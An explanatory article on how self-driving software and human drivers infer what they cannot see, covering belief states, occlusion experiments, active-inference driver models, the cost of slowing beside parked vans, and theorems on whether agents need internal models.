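# World models in self-driving cars: how drivers and machines act on what they cannot see

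## What is a world model, and what gaps does it have to fill?

The software in a self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes using readings from cameras and often also from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Those readings never cover everything that matters. On a residential street, for example, a ball might roll into the road from behind a parked van, with a child running after it. The van hides the child from every sensor on an approaching car. A driver who brakes on seeing the ball does so because a child may be following it, even though nobody in the car has seen one.

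The unseen child is a perceptual gap, which is anything relevant to the next action that the sensors do not pick up. A world model is an internal representation that a driver or a machine uses to fill such gaps, by inferring what it cannot observe and predicting what will follow from an action. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the same two uses in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). His example of inference is a driver who hears metal smash nearby and knows at once that there has been an accident, without seeing the vehicles. It is hard to discuss how much of this ability a self-driving car needs, or how much today's cars have, partly because engineers and companies use "world model" for at least three different kinds of software.

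### The kinds of gap

The van causes an occlusion, which means that one object blocks the view of another. Buildings, lorries and other cars do the same on every trip. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022), a survey of planning under uncertainty, lists occlusion among the main sources of uncertainty in driving, along with poor weather and the behaviour of other people. With occlusion, software can at least use geometry to work out which patches of road its sensors cannot reach.

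Distance hides things more gradually. A person half a metre wide standing 50 metres away spans about half a degree, which is nine or ten pixels in an image that is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. The software then discards some of the detail the camera does capture, because it has to finish its work many times a second. *EponaX* (2026), a driving system that the Horizon Robotics World Model Team tested on roads in Shanghai, compresses the views from its five surround cameras by a factor of 16 and keeps finer detail only for the front.

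Rain, fog, dust and low sun degrade a view without blocking it, and better hardware helps in these conditions. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo argues for radar, saying it works through weather that obscures cameras. Waymo also describes its detailed maps as a "mental memory" that helps when visibility is poor.

Even perfect sensor data can leave the meaning of an object, gesture or situation unclear. What looks like a ball might be a crumpled bag. When a police officer at a crash site waves an arm, the software has to work out whom the wave is for. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the sensible response could be to turn round or take another route.

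Sensors also cannot measure intentions. *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists other road users' destinations, temperaments and plans among the things a car cannot directly observe. Lauri and colleagues describe a pedestrian model with a hidden variable, "reckless" or "cautious", that changes how likely the person is to step out. The driver in LeCun's example slows before a junction in case the other car ignores its stop sign.

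The last kind of gap opens when information from the sensors goes out of date. Suppose the child walked behind the van in plain view four seconds ago, and the cameras now show only the van. Keeping the child in the representation after the child goes out of view is called object permanence, and a system without it loses information it already had. Different kinds of gap can also occur together. A system that keeps the child in its representation still has to predict whether the child will stop at the kerb.

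### Acting on a belief

Engineers call a problem partially observable when the decision-maker cannot directly observe the true state of the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) treats driving as inherently partially observable. The standard remedy is to keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything observed so far. The term "belief" does not imply that the system has a mind.

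Software updates the belief in two steps. It first moves the old belief forward in time, using a model of how things change, and then corrects the result with the new observation, using Bayes' rule:

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum runs over every state s the world might have been in a moment earlier, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one.

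Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose one parked van in a thousand hides a child about to emerge, a ball rolls out ahead of such a child one time in a hundred, and a ball rolls out from behind other vans one time in a hundred thousand. The probability of a child is 0.1 per cent before the ball appears and about 50 per cent afterwards. If half a second then passes with no child appearing, and a child who is there would stay hidden that long nine times in ten, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. The ball may have rolled out of view by then, but the belief still reflects it. The belief summarises all past observations and stays the same size as they accumulate.

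Two ways of choosing an action can now stand side by side:

- reactive policy: action = f(current observation)
- model-based policy: action = f(belief, predicted consequences)

A reactive policy has neither memory nor prediction. It could still brake for the ball, because a network can learn to associate balls on roads with braking without representing a child. Once the ball has left the picture, however, the policy receives an image of a clear road and a parked van, and responds as it would to any similar image. The model-based policy compares what would probably happen if the car kept its speed, slowed or moved over, and weighs each outcome by the probability of a child. Lauri and colleagues warn that purely reactive control may not anticipate a danger early enough. Whether safety past a blind spot strictly requires a model is a separate formal question.

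A belief also makes it possible to value actions that only improve the belief. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with an old textbook puzzle. Behind one of two doors is a tiger, and behind the other is a treasure. Opening the treasure's door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. With no information, opening a door scores −45 points on average. After one listen, opening the indicated door still scores −6.5 on average. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability of being right reaches 97 per cent and the average score for opening rises to about +6.7. It is therefore better to listen before opening either door. Easing off beside the van serves the same purpose, since it takes a second or two and gives the car a wider view round the bumper before it commits itself.

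Nobody solves the full problem exactly in traffic. Exact methods that work out a policy in advance suit problems with up to a few dozen states, according to Lauri and colleagues, and a street has vastly more. Real systems therefore fall somewhere between the two formulas. A network that turns one camera image into a steering command is near the reactive end. The driver-assistance policy that Goff, Hogan and colleagues built at the company comma.ai, described in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), is a little further along because it chooses its next action from the last two seconds of camera features. That memory is too short to include the child who walked behind the van four seconds ago.

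Systems still further along the scale compute consequences before acting. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system called WoTE. It proposes a set of candidate paths, predicts how the scene would look from above over the next few steps for each one, scores the results on criteria such as collisions and progress, and picks the path with the best score. Each predicted sequence of future states under a given plan is called a rollout. A system can also change its place on the scale from moment to moment. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called FutureX switches on its predictive model only when the scene is complex enough.

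### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

A modular system splits driving into stages. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, and planning software then picks a path for the ego vehicle, the car being controlled. Engineers can read the output of each stage, so they can see when a pedestrian is missing from the list. But later stages work only with what they receive. If perception passes on only visible objects, even a good planner can't plan for a hidden child. Goff and colleagues instead criticize the hand-written driving rules built on top of perception, which take a great deal of engineering to extend to unusual situations.

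An end-to-end policy is one trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path or control commands. Engineers commonly train it by imitation learning, in which it learns to copy recorded human driving. In the pure form, they don't train the network explicitly to represent pedestrians, whether visible or hidden. If the recorded drivers slowed down beside parked vans, the network may learn to do the same without containing anything an engineer could identify as "possible child". Waymo objects to the pure form for this reason, and uses separate software to check every path its driving network proposes. The company places its own design between the two types because its components exchange both learned numerical codes, as in an end-to-end network, and explicit objects and road layouts.

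Whether a system is modular or end-to-end does not determine how much it relies on a world model rather than reacting to current input. A modular system can stop tracking an object as soon as it disappears from view, and an end-to-end network can include both memory and prediction.

### Three things called a "world model"

Even specialists use the term "world model" loosely. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, found it applied to video predictors, models of hidden states and any predictive structure that may exist inside a large policy. They define it more narrowly, as a model that predicts how the future changes with the robot's actions, in a form that helps the robot choose what to do. Producing plausible video of the future is not enough. Zidan and colleagues use a similar definition but also require the model to be able to predict several steps ahead. Zeng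 and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, sort the driving literature into four families by purpose: simulating the scene, planning, making artificial data, and reasoning. For the child behind the van, where the software runs matters more than its family, because only software running in the car can affect what the car does in that second.

In a modular system, the world model is the current list of road users, with their estimated positions and likely paths, laid over a map. It runs the whole time the car is driving. It is closely related to the belief state, because the algorithms that update a belief are the ones tracking engineers call filters. However, it can fall short of the stricter definitions if its predictions don't depend on what the ego vehicle does. For example, the software might predict that a cyclist will continue straight on whether or not the ego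 vehicle pulls out.

Inside a trained policy, "world model" refers to a predictive representation, a set of internal numbers that training has shaped to carry information about what happens next. This representation is active on the road, but the policy may not compute explicit predictions there. WoTE computes its rollouts while driving, but *EponaX* made such predictions only during training, when extra parts of the network had to predict the appearance, depth and content of scenes up to 20 seconds ahead. This pushed the shared core to encode how traffic develops. On the car, only the part that plans the path remains, and it turns three observations into a six-second path without computing a picture of the future. It would take an experiment to find out whether the core still holds something like a possible child, because that can't be inferred from the training method.

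The remaining meaning is a generator of artificial scenes. Waymo (2026) describes one called the Waymo World Model, which produces matching camera and lidar data for situations that the company's cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the weather, the street layout or the car's own actions and watch how the scene responds. Such a generator is a driving world model in the full sense, a trained network that predicts future driving scenes from the present scene and a chosen action. Developers use it for training and testing, but it does not run in the car on the street. Goff and colleagues trained their policy inside such a generator and then installed only the policy. A generator can help with the van only in advance, by supplying thousands of artificial scenes with vans and children for training.

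Product names blur these distinctions. Huawei keeps them fairly clear, with a "World Engine" in the cloud and a "World Action Model" in the vehicle. KrASIA's *Huawei’s Qiankun 4.0 targets Level 3 driving autonomy* describes an earlier version of this split, in which the cloud part generates difficult scenarios and the in-car part learns to drive through them. Waymo uses "world model" for both its scene generator and its Foundation Model, the large network from which it derives its driving, simulation and evaluation software. The full-size versions of that network are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those.

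The Chinese carmaker NIO's use of "world model" is the hardest to interpret. NIO (2024) announced a world model that could simulate 216 possible scenarios in 100 milliseconds to find the best decision, which sounds as if the car makes predictions while driving. A year later, the trade site ChinaEVHome's *Can NIO’s World Model Compete with Tesla and Li Auto?* (2025) described the base version as a model for training, distinct from the one deployed in vehicles. NIO (2026) then reported sending the latest "NIO WorldModel" to more than 700,000 users, while listing "world model" as one of three layers in the method for training it. A buyer can't tell from the name alone how many futures, if any, the car compares as it drives.

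## How do human drivers fill in what they cannot see?

Psychologists also cannot directly observe how many possible futures a human driver compares, so they infer what drivers predict from how they behave when part of the view is missing. The most direct method is to block the driver's view.

### Driving with the view cut off

In the 1960s John Senders, who studied how people work with machines, drove on a highway in a motorcycle helmet with a sandblasted visor. The visor let in light but no detail, as he recalled in Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011). A timer raised it for between a quarter of a second and a second, then dropped it.

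Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, ran the experiment in two forms. In one, they fixed how long the visor stayed down, from 1 to 9 seconds, and let the driver choose the speed. Drivers slowed down when the blind intervals were longer. In the other, they fixed the speed, from 22 to 60 miles per hour, and let the driver decide when to look again. Drivers asked to look sooner when the car was going faster. Both ranges are reported by de Winter, Saffarian and Senders (2022) in *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*.

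The trade-off was close to proportional for at least one participant, J.W.S. (Senders's own initials). Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues recalculated that driver's highway results in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited* (2016) and found that he drove about 30 metres blind whatever his speed. That distance takes three seconds to cover at 22 miles per hour and just over one second at 60.

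Senders and colleagues explained the trade-off by the driver's growing uncertainty. While the visor is down, the driver relies on a picture of the road from the last glimpse, which goes out of date. Gusts and bumps push the car sideways in its lane, and the traffic ahead may do something new. Once the uncertainty reaches the most the driver will tolerate, the driver has to look again. In belief-state terms, the driver keeps running the prediction step without the correction step, so the range of possible situations widens until a glimpse narrows it.

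Kujala and colleagues turned this idea into a simple formula:

uncertainty = events per metre of road × speed × time since the last glimpse

An "event" is anything the driver has to keep track of, such as a bend, a sign or an approaching car. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so a driver with a fixed tolerance should look again after a certain distance, which should be shorter on busier roads. The team tested this on 97 drivers in a simulator whose screens stayed blank except for half a second after each press of a paddle. On average, the drivers covered 3.8 metres blind at intersections, 9.9 metres on suburban roads and 15.5 metres on highways. The average blind time varied much less, between 0.67 and 0.95 seconds, because people chose their speed to suit the road. Individual drivers differed widely, with a typical blind distance on the highway of about 7 metres for a driver near the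 cautious end of the group and 23 metres for one near the bold end. The team had offered cinema tickets for accurate driving with little viewing, so these figures describe people who were trying to look as seldom as they comfortably could.

Other experiments have found the same kind of adjustment. In *Attentional Demand as a Measure of the Influence of Visibility Conditions*, an early follow-up, six drivers steered round a slalom course in darkened goggles and looked more often the darker the goggles were. In *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models*, Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues (2017) had 18 people follow a simulated car with the view of their own lane blocked. For each second they chose to drive blind, people left roughly one extra second of gap to the car in front. In *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention*, Pekkanen,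 Lappi and colleagues (2018) found the link between gap and blind time again with 40 drivers, in a real car on a test track and in virtual reality.

In their 2018 work, Pekkanen and colleagues also conclude that drivers may need much less than a full and accurate world model, because perception only has to supply what is relevant to action. In their computer model of a driver, a new glance depends on uncertainty about what to do, and uncertainty about the scene matters only so far as it affects that decision. For example, if the car ahead is somewhere between 80 and 120 metres away, and the right response is to hold the same speed anywhere in that range, the driver has no need to look.

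In occlusion experiments, staying in lane for a second without seeing the road is weak evidence of prediction, because on a straight road a driver can do that by holding the wheel still. The way drivers time their glances to suit speed, bends and traffic is stronger evidence. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) covered 57 studies and found this pattern repeatedly. Some of those studies also found that experienced drivers could carry out simple steering manoeuvres between glimpses and were better at estimating where the car was while they couldn't see. But the method usually blocks the whole scene at once, so it can't show which objects a driver is keeping in mind. It also reveals little about how drivers anticipate something they haven't seen, such as a child behind a van, because a driver in a visor is mostly extrapolating from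 things seen a moment ago.

Drivers who correctly predict that the car ahead is braking can still hit it if they respond late. De Winter and colleagues had 12 people follow a simulated car at about 60 miles per hour, and blanked the screens when it began to brake. The participants knew that a blank screen meant the car was braking, but were told to wait until the picture returned before braking themselves. When they followed half a second behind and the lead car braked hard, they collided in 67 per cent of trials with a 0.4-second blackout, about as long as a glance at the speedometer, and in 30 per cent of trials with no blackout. The lead car showed no brake lights in either case. Drivers couldn't make up the lost time by braking harder because they were already pressing the brake as far as was useful.

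### Predicting first and checking afterwards

According to predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, the brain predicts its sensory input all the time, not only when sight is blocked, as in the visor experiments. It uses the actual input mainly to check and correct those predictions. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017) applied the theory to driving in *Great expectations*.

Their simplest example is a driver who follows a car at a steady distance and expects its image to stay the same size. If the car ahead brakes, its image grows, an effect called looming, and the mismatch with the driver's expectation is a prediction error. In the theory, the driver can remove this error through perception, by accepting that the gap is closing, or through action, by braking until the image stops growing.

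Drivers make predictions at several levels. Expecting to cross an intersection sharpens a driver's more detailed expectations about where pedestrians might step out. The driver also estimates how much to trust each prediction and the evidence against it. The theory calls this estimate precision. In fog, for example, it makes sense to steer by nearby lane markings and give little weight to the blurred bend in the distance. When precision is low, it can be worth acting just to find out more, as a driver does by checking the mirror before overtaking.

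Experience adjusts all of a driver's predictions to the patterns of the roads they drive on. This would explain how someone can expect a child to step out from behind a van without having seen a child there that day. However, the 2017 account is conceptual. It reinterprets known behaviour and suggests experiments, but explanations based on prediction error are easy to construct after the fact. A stricter test requires expressing the predictions as numbers and checking what driving they produce.

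### A simulated driver passes a parked bus

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Waymo and two American universities, describes such a model. It uses active inference, a mathematical framework related to predictive processing, in which one score covers both reaching a goal and gaining information. In its main scenario, a car approaches a large parked vehicle, such as a bus, that may hide a pedestrian.

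The model represents its belief as a set of particles, each a complete guess about the situation. In some particles a pedestrian stands behind the bus, and in the others nobody does. If the model's belief that a pedestrian is there is 20 per cent, the particles containing one carry a fifth of the total weight. While the bus blocks the view, the weights don't change. When the spot comes into sight, the particles that don't match the observation lose their weight.

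Every 0.2 seconds, the software generates a batch of candidate plans, each a sequence of accelerations covering the next four seconds. It plays every plan forward on the particles and scores the results. It then generates new plans similar to the best ones, repeats this a few times, carries out only the first action and starts again with fresh observations. The score is called expected free energy, and lower is better:

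score of a plan = − (expected log probability of the preferred observations) − (expected information gain)

The first term measures how well the plan is likely to satisfy the driver's preferences, which Engström and colleagues set by hand. The driver prefers a speed near 10 metres per second (36 km/h), gentle acceleration and braking, a position near the middle of the lane, and no conflict with a pedestrian. In the published settings, each time step at 8 metres per second scores 2 points worse than one at 10, while each step of braking at 3 metres per second squared scores 18 points worse than a step at steady speed. Easing off early therefore loses far fewer points than braking hard later.

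The second term measures how much the plan's observations are expected to change the belief. If we consider only whether a pedestrian is there, a 20 per cent belief leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty (−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8). A plan that brings the spot into view within four seconds is expected to remove all of that uncertainty, while a plan that stays behind the bus removes none.

In the first simulation, the car starts at 10 metres per second with the 20 per cent belief and can only drive straight. It slows down as it approaches the bus. After about three seconds, it can see behind the bus as a by-product of moving forward. Nobody is there, so it speeds up again. This looks like sensible human driving, and it comes entirely from the first term of the score. The model slows the car because some of its particles contain a pedestrian whom the car might otherwise reach too fast.

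The second term matters once the car can also move sideways. The simulated driver then edges left within the lane, which opens up the view about a second earlier and lets the car regain speed sooner. Engström and colleagues also ran both versions with the simulated driver completely certain that no pedestrian was there. The car then neither slowed nor moved over, because the driver saw no risk to guard against and had no uncertainty to resolve.

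These simulations compare versions of the model with one another, not with recorded human drivers. They also greatly simplify the street, with at most one pedestrian, who can stand in only one place and always steps out if present. Most importantly, Engström and colleagues supplied the 20 per cent figure themselves, so the model shows how a driver could use a belief about a hidden person but does not explain how the driver came to have it. A habit of easing off beside parked buses would also produce the slowing in the first simulation.

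### When another driver breaks the rules

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared an extended version of the model with human data. The uncertainty here is mainly about what another driver will do, since the other vehicle is usually in plain view.

The extended model has to estimate the distance and speed of other cars from the size of each car's image and how fast that image grows. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold, so, like people, it is slow to detect that a distant car is braking. When it predicts where another car will go, it favours paths that follow the rules, such as staying in lane or giving way. If the other car starts to break a rule, the model stops relying on that assumption and gives more weight to any path the car could physically take.

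The model also searches for a completely new plan only when a running total passes a threshold. The total grows for as long as the current plan looks likely to turn out badly. In one simulated case, a car ahead began braking at 0.8 seconds. The model detected this at 1.4 seconds and chose emergency braking at 2.0 seconds. After an allowance for moving the foot between pedals, its own car began to slow at 2.2 seconds, 1.4 seconds after the car ahead began braking.

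Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to fit two situations. In the first, a lead car brakes suddenly, and they used published summaries of how people brake. In the second, an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane, and the data came from a British simulator study with 21 or 22 people in each version. When the oncoming car cut across steeply or slightly, most people avoided it. When it took an intermediate path straight at the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of its runs. The model's predictions of the other car's path were widely spread and favoured a return to its own lane, so no escape route looked safe until it was too late. The model's limited search for plans also contributed. When the team increased the number of plans it examined tenfold, the crash rate fell to 52 per cent.

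They then used the same parameter values for a third situation, from a Canadian simulator study, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. People mostly avoided the collision if the other car had first been standing still, and often crashed if it turned without stopping. The model did the same, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

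This is a good result because a model merely tuned to reproduce the first two situations could easily have failed on the third. The team also removed parts of the model one at a time, and none of the seven reduced versions matched people as well across all three situations, so the parts do improve the match within this design. Without the looming threshold, for instance, the model braked too early when following at longer distances.

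It is much weaker evidence that drivers' brains work this way, because a different mechanism could produce the same reaction times and crash rates. Although the parameters were unchanged, Schumann and colleagues programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation, so the model did not have to infer that the turning car should yield. The model also steered at least half a second later than people did when the oncoming car intruded only slightly, and its reaction times varied less than theirs.

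The collision tests provide the least evidence about information seeking, the idea that gives active inference its name. When Schumann and colleagues removed the term for information gain, the results barely changed, because a driver facing a sudden swerve has little opportunity to seek information. They acknowledge that without the term, their model would resemble an established engineering method that plans over a belief state. The model's fit does support the broader claim that people act on uncertain predictions and strongly assume that others will obey the rules.

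Without that assumption, the model reacted faster to the turning car and avoided nearly every collision. In ordinary traffic, however, this version was unrealistically cautious. It had to prepare for every car to do anything physically possible, and a driver who did that could not make much progress through a city.

### Learning where to look

If experience supplies a driver's expectations, new drivers should be worse at anticipating hazards, especially hidden ones. In the United States, something blocked the driver's view of the pedestrian in 13 per cent of pedestrian crashes and 17 per cent of pedestrian deaths between 2005 and 2009, according to government figures cited in *Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving*.

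Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) describe a shift in how researchers explain the high death rate of new drivers, from risk-taking or poor control of the car to a failure to pick up the information that would reveal a risk. To test the newer explanation, they tracked the eye movements of 72 people in 16 risky simulator scenarios. A third of the participants were 16-year-olds who had been driving for six months or less, and the rest were younger and older experienced drivers. Eye movements suit the question because a driver who looks towards the edge of a parked truck before anyone has appeared there cannot be reacting to something visible at that spot.

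Studies that compare beginners with experienced drivers generally support the newer explanation. *Self-explaining roads*, a review of how road design affects perception, reports that experienced drivers search more widely from side to side, pause more briefly on each spot, and adapt their search to the type of road, while novices tend to search the same way everywhere. In one experiment it covers, all drivers looked at the conspicuous things in filmed road scenes, but only the experienced ones looked at inconspicuous things that mattered for driving. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response*, which also used video, experienced drivers responded faster than novices and to more of the hazards.

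In the simulator study of 97 drivers, experienced drivers kept to their lane more accurately than beginners who drove similar distances blind, but they did not choose markedly longer blind distances. These comparisons don't isolate a world model as the cause. Experienced drivers also have more attention to spare, because steering has become automatic, and they may have learned simple rules about where to look. The 2023 bus simulations suggest how a missing expectation could matter on its own. A beginner who doesn't consider that a pedestrian might be hidden would drive past the bus like the falsely certain model, even with good eyesight and reflexes.

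### When the expectation is wrong

Years of practice can also teach drivers where not to look. In the 1990s, when two-way cycle lanes were becoming common in Sweden and Finland, Heikki Summala and Mikko Räsänen investigated collisions between cars and bicycles. Crashes were more frequent when a driver was turning right and the cyclist came from the right. Roadside observations suggested that this was because drivers checked to the left, where traffic had nearly always come from, and not enough to the right. The cyclists had right of way and assumed that the drivers had seen them. Engström and colleagues use the case to illustrate that a wrong prediction is particularly dangerous when the driver is highly confident in it.

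Those drivers did not look, but in other crashes a driver looks towards another road user and still fails to notice them. Researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error. Under predictive processing, this could happen because a confident expectation of an empty road outweighs a faint signal that someone is there. The 2017 account does not test that idea, and it warns against applying the label too freely.

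Its counterexample comes from a real near-crash. A driver was approaching a truck that was about to leave the road, and did not slow down even though the truck's image was growing quickly. Engström and colleagues suggest that the driver probably saw the truck and expected it to be gone in time, as exiting trucks usually are, rather than being inattentive or slow to react. But the truck had stopped because another vehicle, which the driver had not noticed, was blocking its exit. They report a similar pattern in three of 30 heavy-vehicle crashes, where drivers kept up their speed on a slip road behind a stopped vehicle, apparently expecting to merge into a gap that did not open.

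An expectation that is usually correct can also lead to a crash. Drivers with right of way at an intersection are usually right to assume that nobody will pull out. In recordings of crashes, drivers in that position often had neither slowed nor scanned the intersection before another vehicle turned across their path. Slowing and scanning would probably have prevented many of the collisions. It is harder to say whether the drivers should have slowed, because slowing at every such intersection also has drawbacks.

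In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Crashes fell significantly, although many people had expected more of them, and it took two years for the number to return to its old level. Engström and colleagues interpret this as drivers suddenly distrusting their own predictions and taking more care until the new side of the road became familiar. Crash totals alone can't separate that effect from everything else that changed with the switch, but the gradual return is what we would expect if their explanation is right.

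## Does safe driving past a blind spot require an internal model?

After Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, drivers apparently made up for unreliable expectations by taking more care. A self-driving car could likewise pass every parked van slowly enough to stop for anyone who stepped out. Its software would then not need to represent children, balls or schools. But this would make trips longer, and a car that slows only where someone is likely to step out needs some way to judge which vans those are.

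### What slowing down costs

Suppose a child may step out from behind a van 8 metres ahead of the car. The software takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and the brakes then take 7 metres per second off the speed every second. The car needs room both to respond and to brake:

stopping distance = speed × 0.5 + speed² ÷ (2 × 7)

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car needs 5.0 + 7.1 = 12.1 metres to stop. It brakes for only 3 metres before hitting the child at √(100 − 2 × 7 × 3) = 7.6 metres per second, or 27 km/h. At 7 metres per second, it needs 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.0 metres and stops a metre short of the child.

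| Speed beside the van | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child | Time lost over 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12.1 m | 7.6 m/s | none |
| 8 m/s | 8.6 m | 2.8 m/s | 0.8 s |
| 7 m/s | 7.0 m | stops in time | 1.3 s |
| 5 m/s | 4.3 m | stops in time | 3.0 s |

The last column shows how much longer it takes to drive 30 metres at the lower speed than at 10 metres per second, ignoring the time spent changing speed. Slowing from 10 to 8 metres per second adds less than a second but removes more than 60 per cent of the impact speed.

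Slowing to 7 metres per second is worth it if the probability of a child, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the cost of the delay. The break-even point is therefore:

threshold probability = cost of delay ÷ harm avoided

Setting the threshold requires putting a value on both the delay and the collision. Suppose a delay costs $20 an hour and a collision at 27 km/h does $1 million of harm, averaged over outcomes from bruises to death. The 1.3 seconds then cost about 0.7 cents, and the threshold is about one in 140 million. If the delay holds up ten people instead of one, the threshold rises to one in 14 million. If we also value the harm at $10 million, it falls back to one in 140 million. People can reasonably disagree about these values, but any choice of them produces a threshold.

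It should be compared with the chance that a child steps out too late for a car at full speed to stop. The earlier figure of one van in a thousand simplified the arithmetic of Bayes' rule but is far too high for an ordinary street. At that rate, a driver who passed 20 parked vans a day would see a child step out about every seven weeks.

### Where the probability comes from

The part of the image where the child would be shows the side of a van. The van looks the same whether or not a child is behind it, so the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal and that part of the image doesn't change the odds that a child is there. Only other evidence can change them, such as the time of day, a school sign, a playground on the map or a ball in the road. In the active inference model of the parked bus, the researchers had to supply the odds by hand.

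Some more invented figures show how much context can matter. Suppose that outside a primary school, a child steps out at the wrong moment on one pass in a million at home time and on one pass in a billion at three in the morning. With a threshold of one in 140 million, the car should slow beside a van in the afternoon but keep its speed beside the same van at night. In the earlier example, a ball was a thousand times more likely with a child behind it than without one. A ball rolling out at night would therefore raise the chance of a child from one in a billion to one in a million, which is enough to make slowing worthwhile.

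Slowing down beside a school sign at home time does not require a world model. A reactive policy can learn to do it, just as it can learn to brake for a ball, if the software receives the time as an input. Such a policy could choose the right speed on the street it learned from, though it might do badly in a town where schools finish at a different hour.

### Same view, different past

A reactive policy, which acts only on the current camera image, can fail when the evidence of a hazard is no longer visible. Suppose two drives end with the same image of a parked van. On the first, a child walked behind the van four seconds ago, and the chance of the child stepping out at the wrong moment is perhaps one in a hundred. On the second, nobody did, and the chance is one in a billion. The car should slow down on the first drive and continue at full speed on the second, but a reactive policy must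 do the same thing on both, so it gets one of them wrong.

The argument shows that no reactive policy can be best on both drives, but it doesn't rule out a safe one. A policy that slows beside every van protects the child and loses only 1.3 seconds when nobody is there. On a 600-metre street lined with vans, the delay comes to about 26 seconds.

Choosing actions at random can make up for a lack of memory in some tasks, but it isn't a safe way to drive past a blind spot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with two places that look identical but need different actions. A fixed rule without memory never gets through both, while a rule that picks actions at random eventually does, because failed attempts do no harm. A car that slowed beside a random half of all vans would pass half the hidden children at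 full speed.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, turns the memory argument into a theorem about bets. An agent, meaning any decision-maker, bets yes or no on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Take two histories that end in the same observation, and suppose the agent's memory stores them identically. If "yes" has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other, then the agent's average regret, the share of achievable success that it loses, is at least

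½ × 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ)

If the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent, γ is 0.4 and the loss is at least 44 per cent. For example, an agent that always bets yes does as well as possible after one history, but after the other it wins only 10 per cent of the time, when it could have won 90 per cent of the time by betting no.

The theorem covers imperfect and randomised agents, but it is a poor fit for the hidden child case because its bets weigh both kinds of mistake equally. If the chance that a child steps out is one in a hundred after one history and one in a billion after the other, "no child" is the right bet both times, so the theorem gives no reason for the agent's memory to distinguish the two histories. They call for different driving only because slowing down needlessly loses a second, while failing to slow down may kill a child.

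Nayebi also analyses choices between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, which reveal the event's probability. With 100 evenly spaced lotteries, however, even a perfect agent's choices are only guaranteed to reveal it to within about half a percentage point. This is far too coarse for a threshold of one in 140 million. For driving, the plain argument from two histories, with real costs included, is more convincing than the theorem built on it.

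### The good regulator theorem

A much older result appears to settle the question for any controller. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, things that act to keep outcomes under control, such as an airport control tower or a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. They consider a regulator successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by low entropy.

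Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could make its outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common, so it is not the best possible regulator. The best regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model of the system.

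This is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth points out that a rule that passes its input straight through would qualify. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a rule that responds to every state with the same action would also qualify. By this standard, a car that goes on green and stops on red contains a model of the traffic light. Success is also measured oddly, by how predictable the outcomes are, so a car that crashed into every van it met would score perfectly.

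A more basic problem for blind spots is that the proof assumes, as Wentworth notes, that the regulator has perfect information about the state of the system. A parked van hides part of that state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly concludes that the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem therefore provides almost no evidence about what a car needs to pass a van safely.

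Conant and Ashby make a less famous distinction that is more useful here, between regulators that respond to errors and regulators that respond to causes. A cow's brain can generate heat when the blood cools, but if icy air blows past the animal, its skin senses the cold and its blood temperature rises without falling first. Braking when the child appears is control by error, and easing off at the sight of the ball is control by cause. Conant and Ashby show that control by error always leaves some variation in the outcomes, while control by cause can in principle remove it. But the cow needs no model of the weather to respond this way, because anticipation can itself be a reflex set off by an earlier sign.

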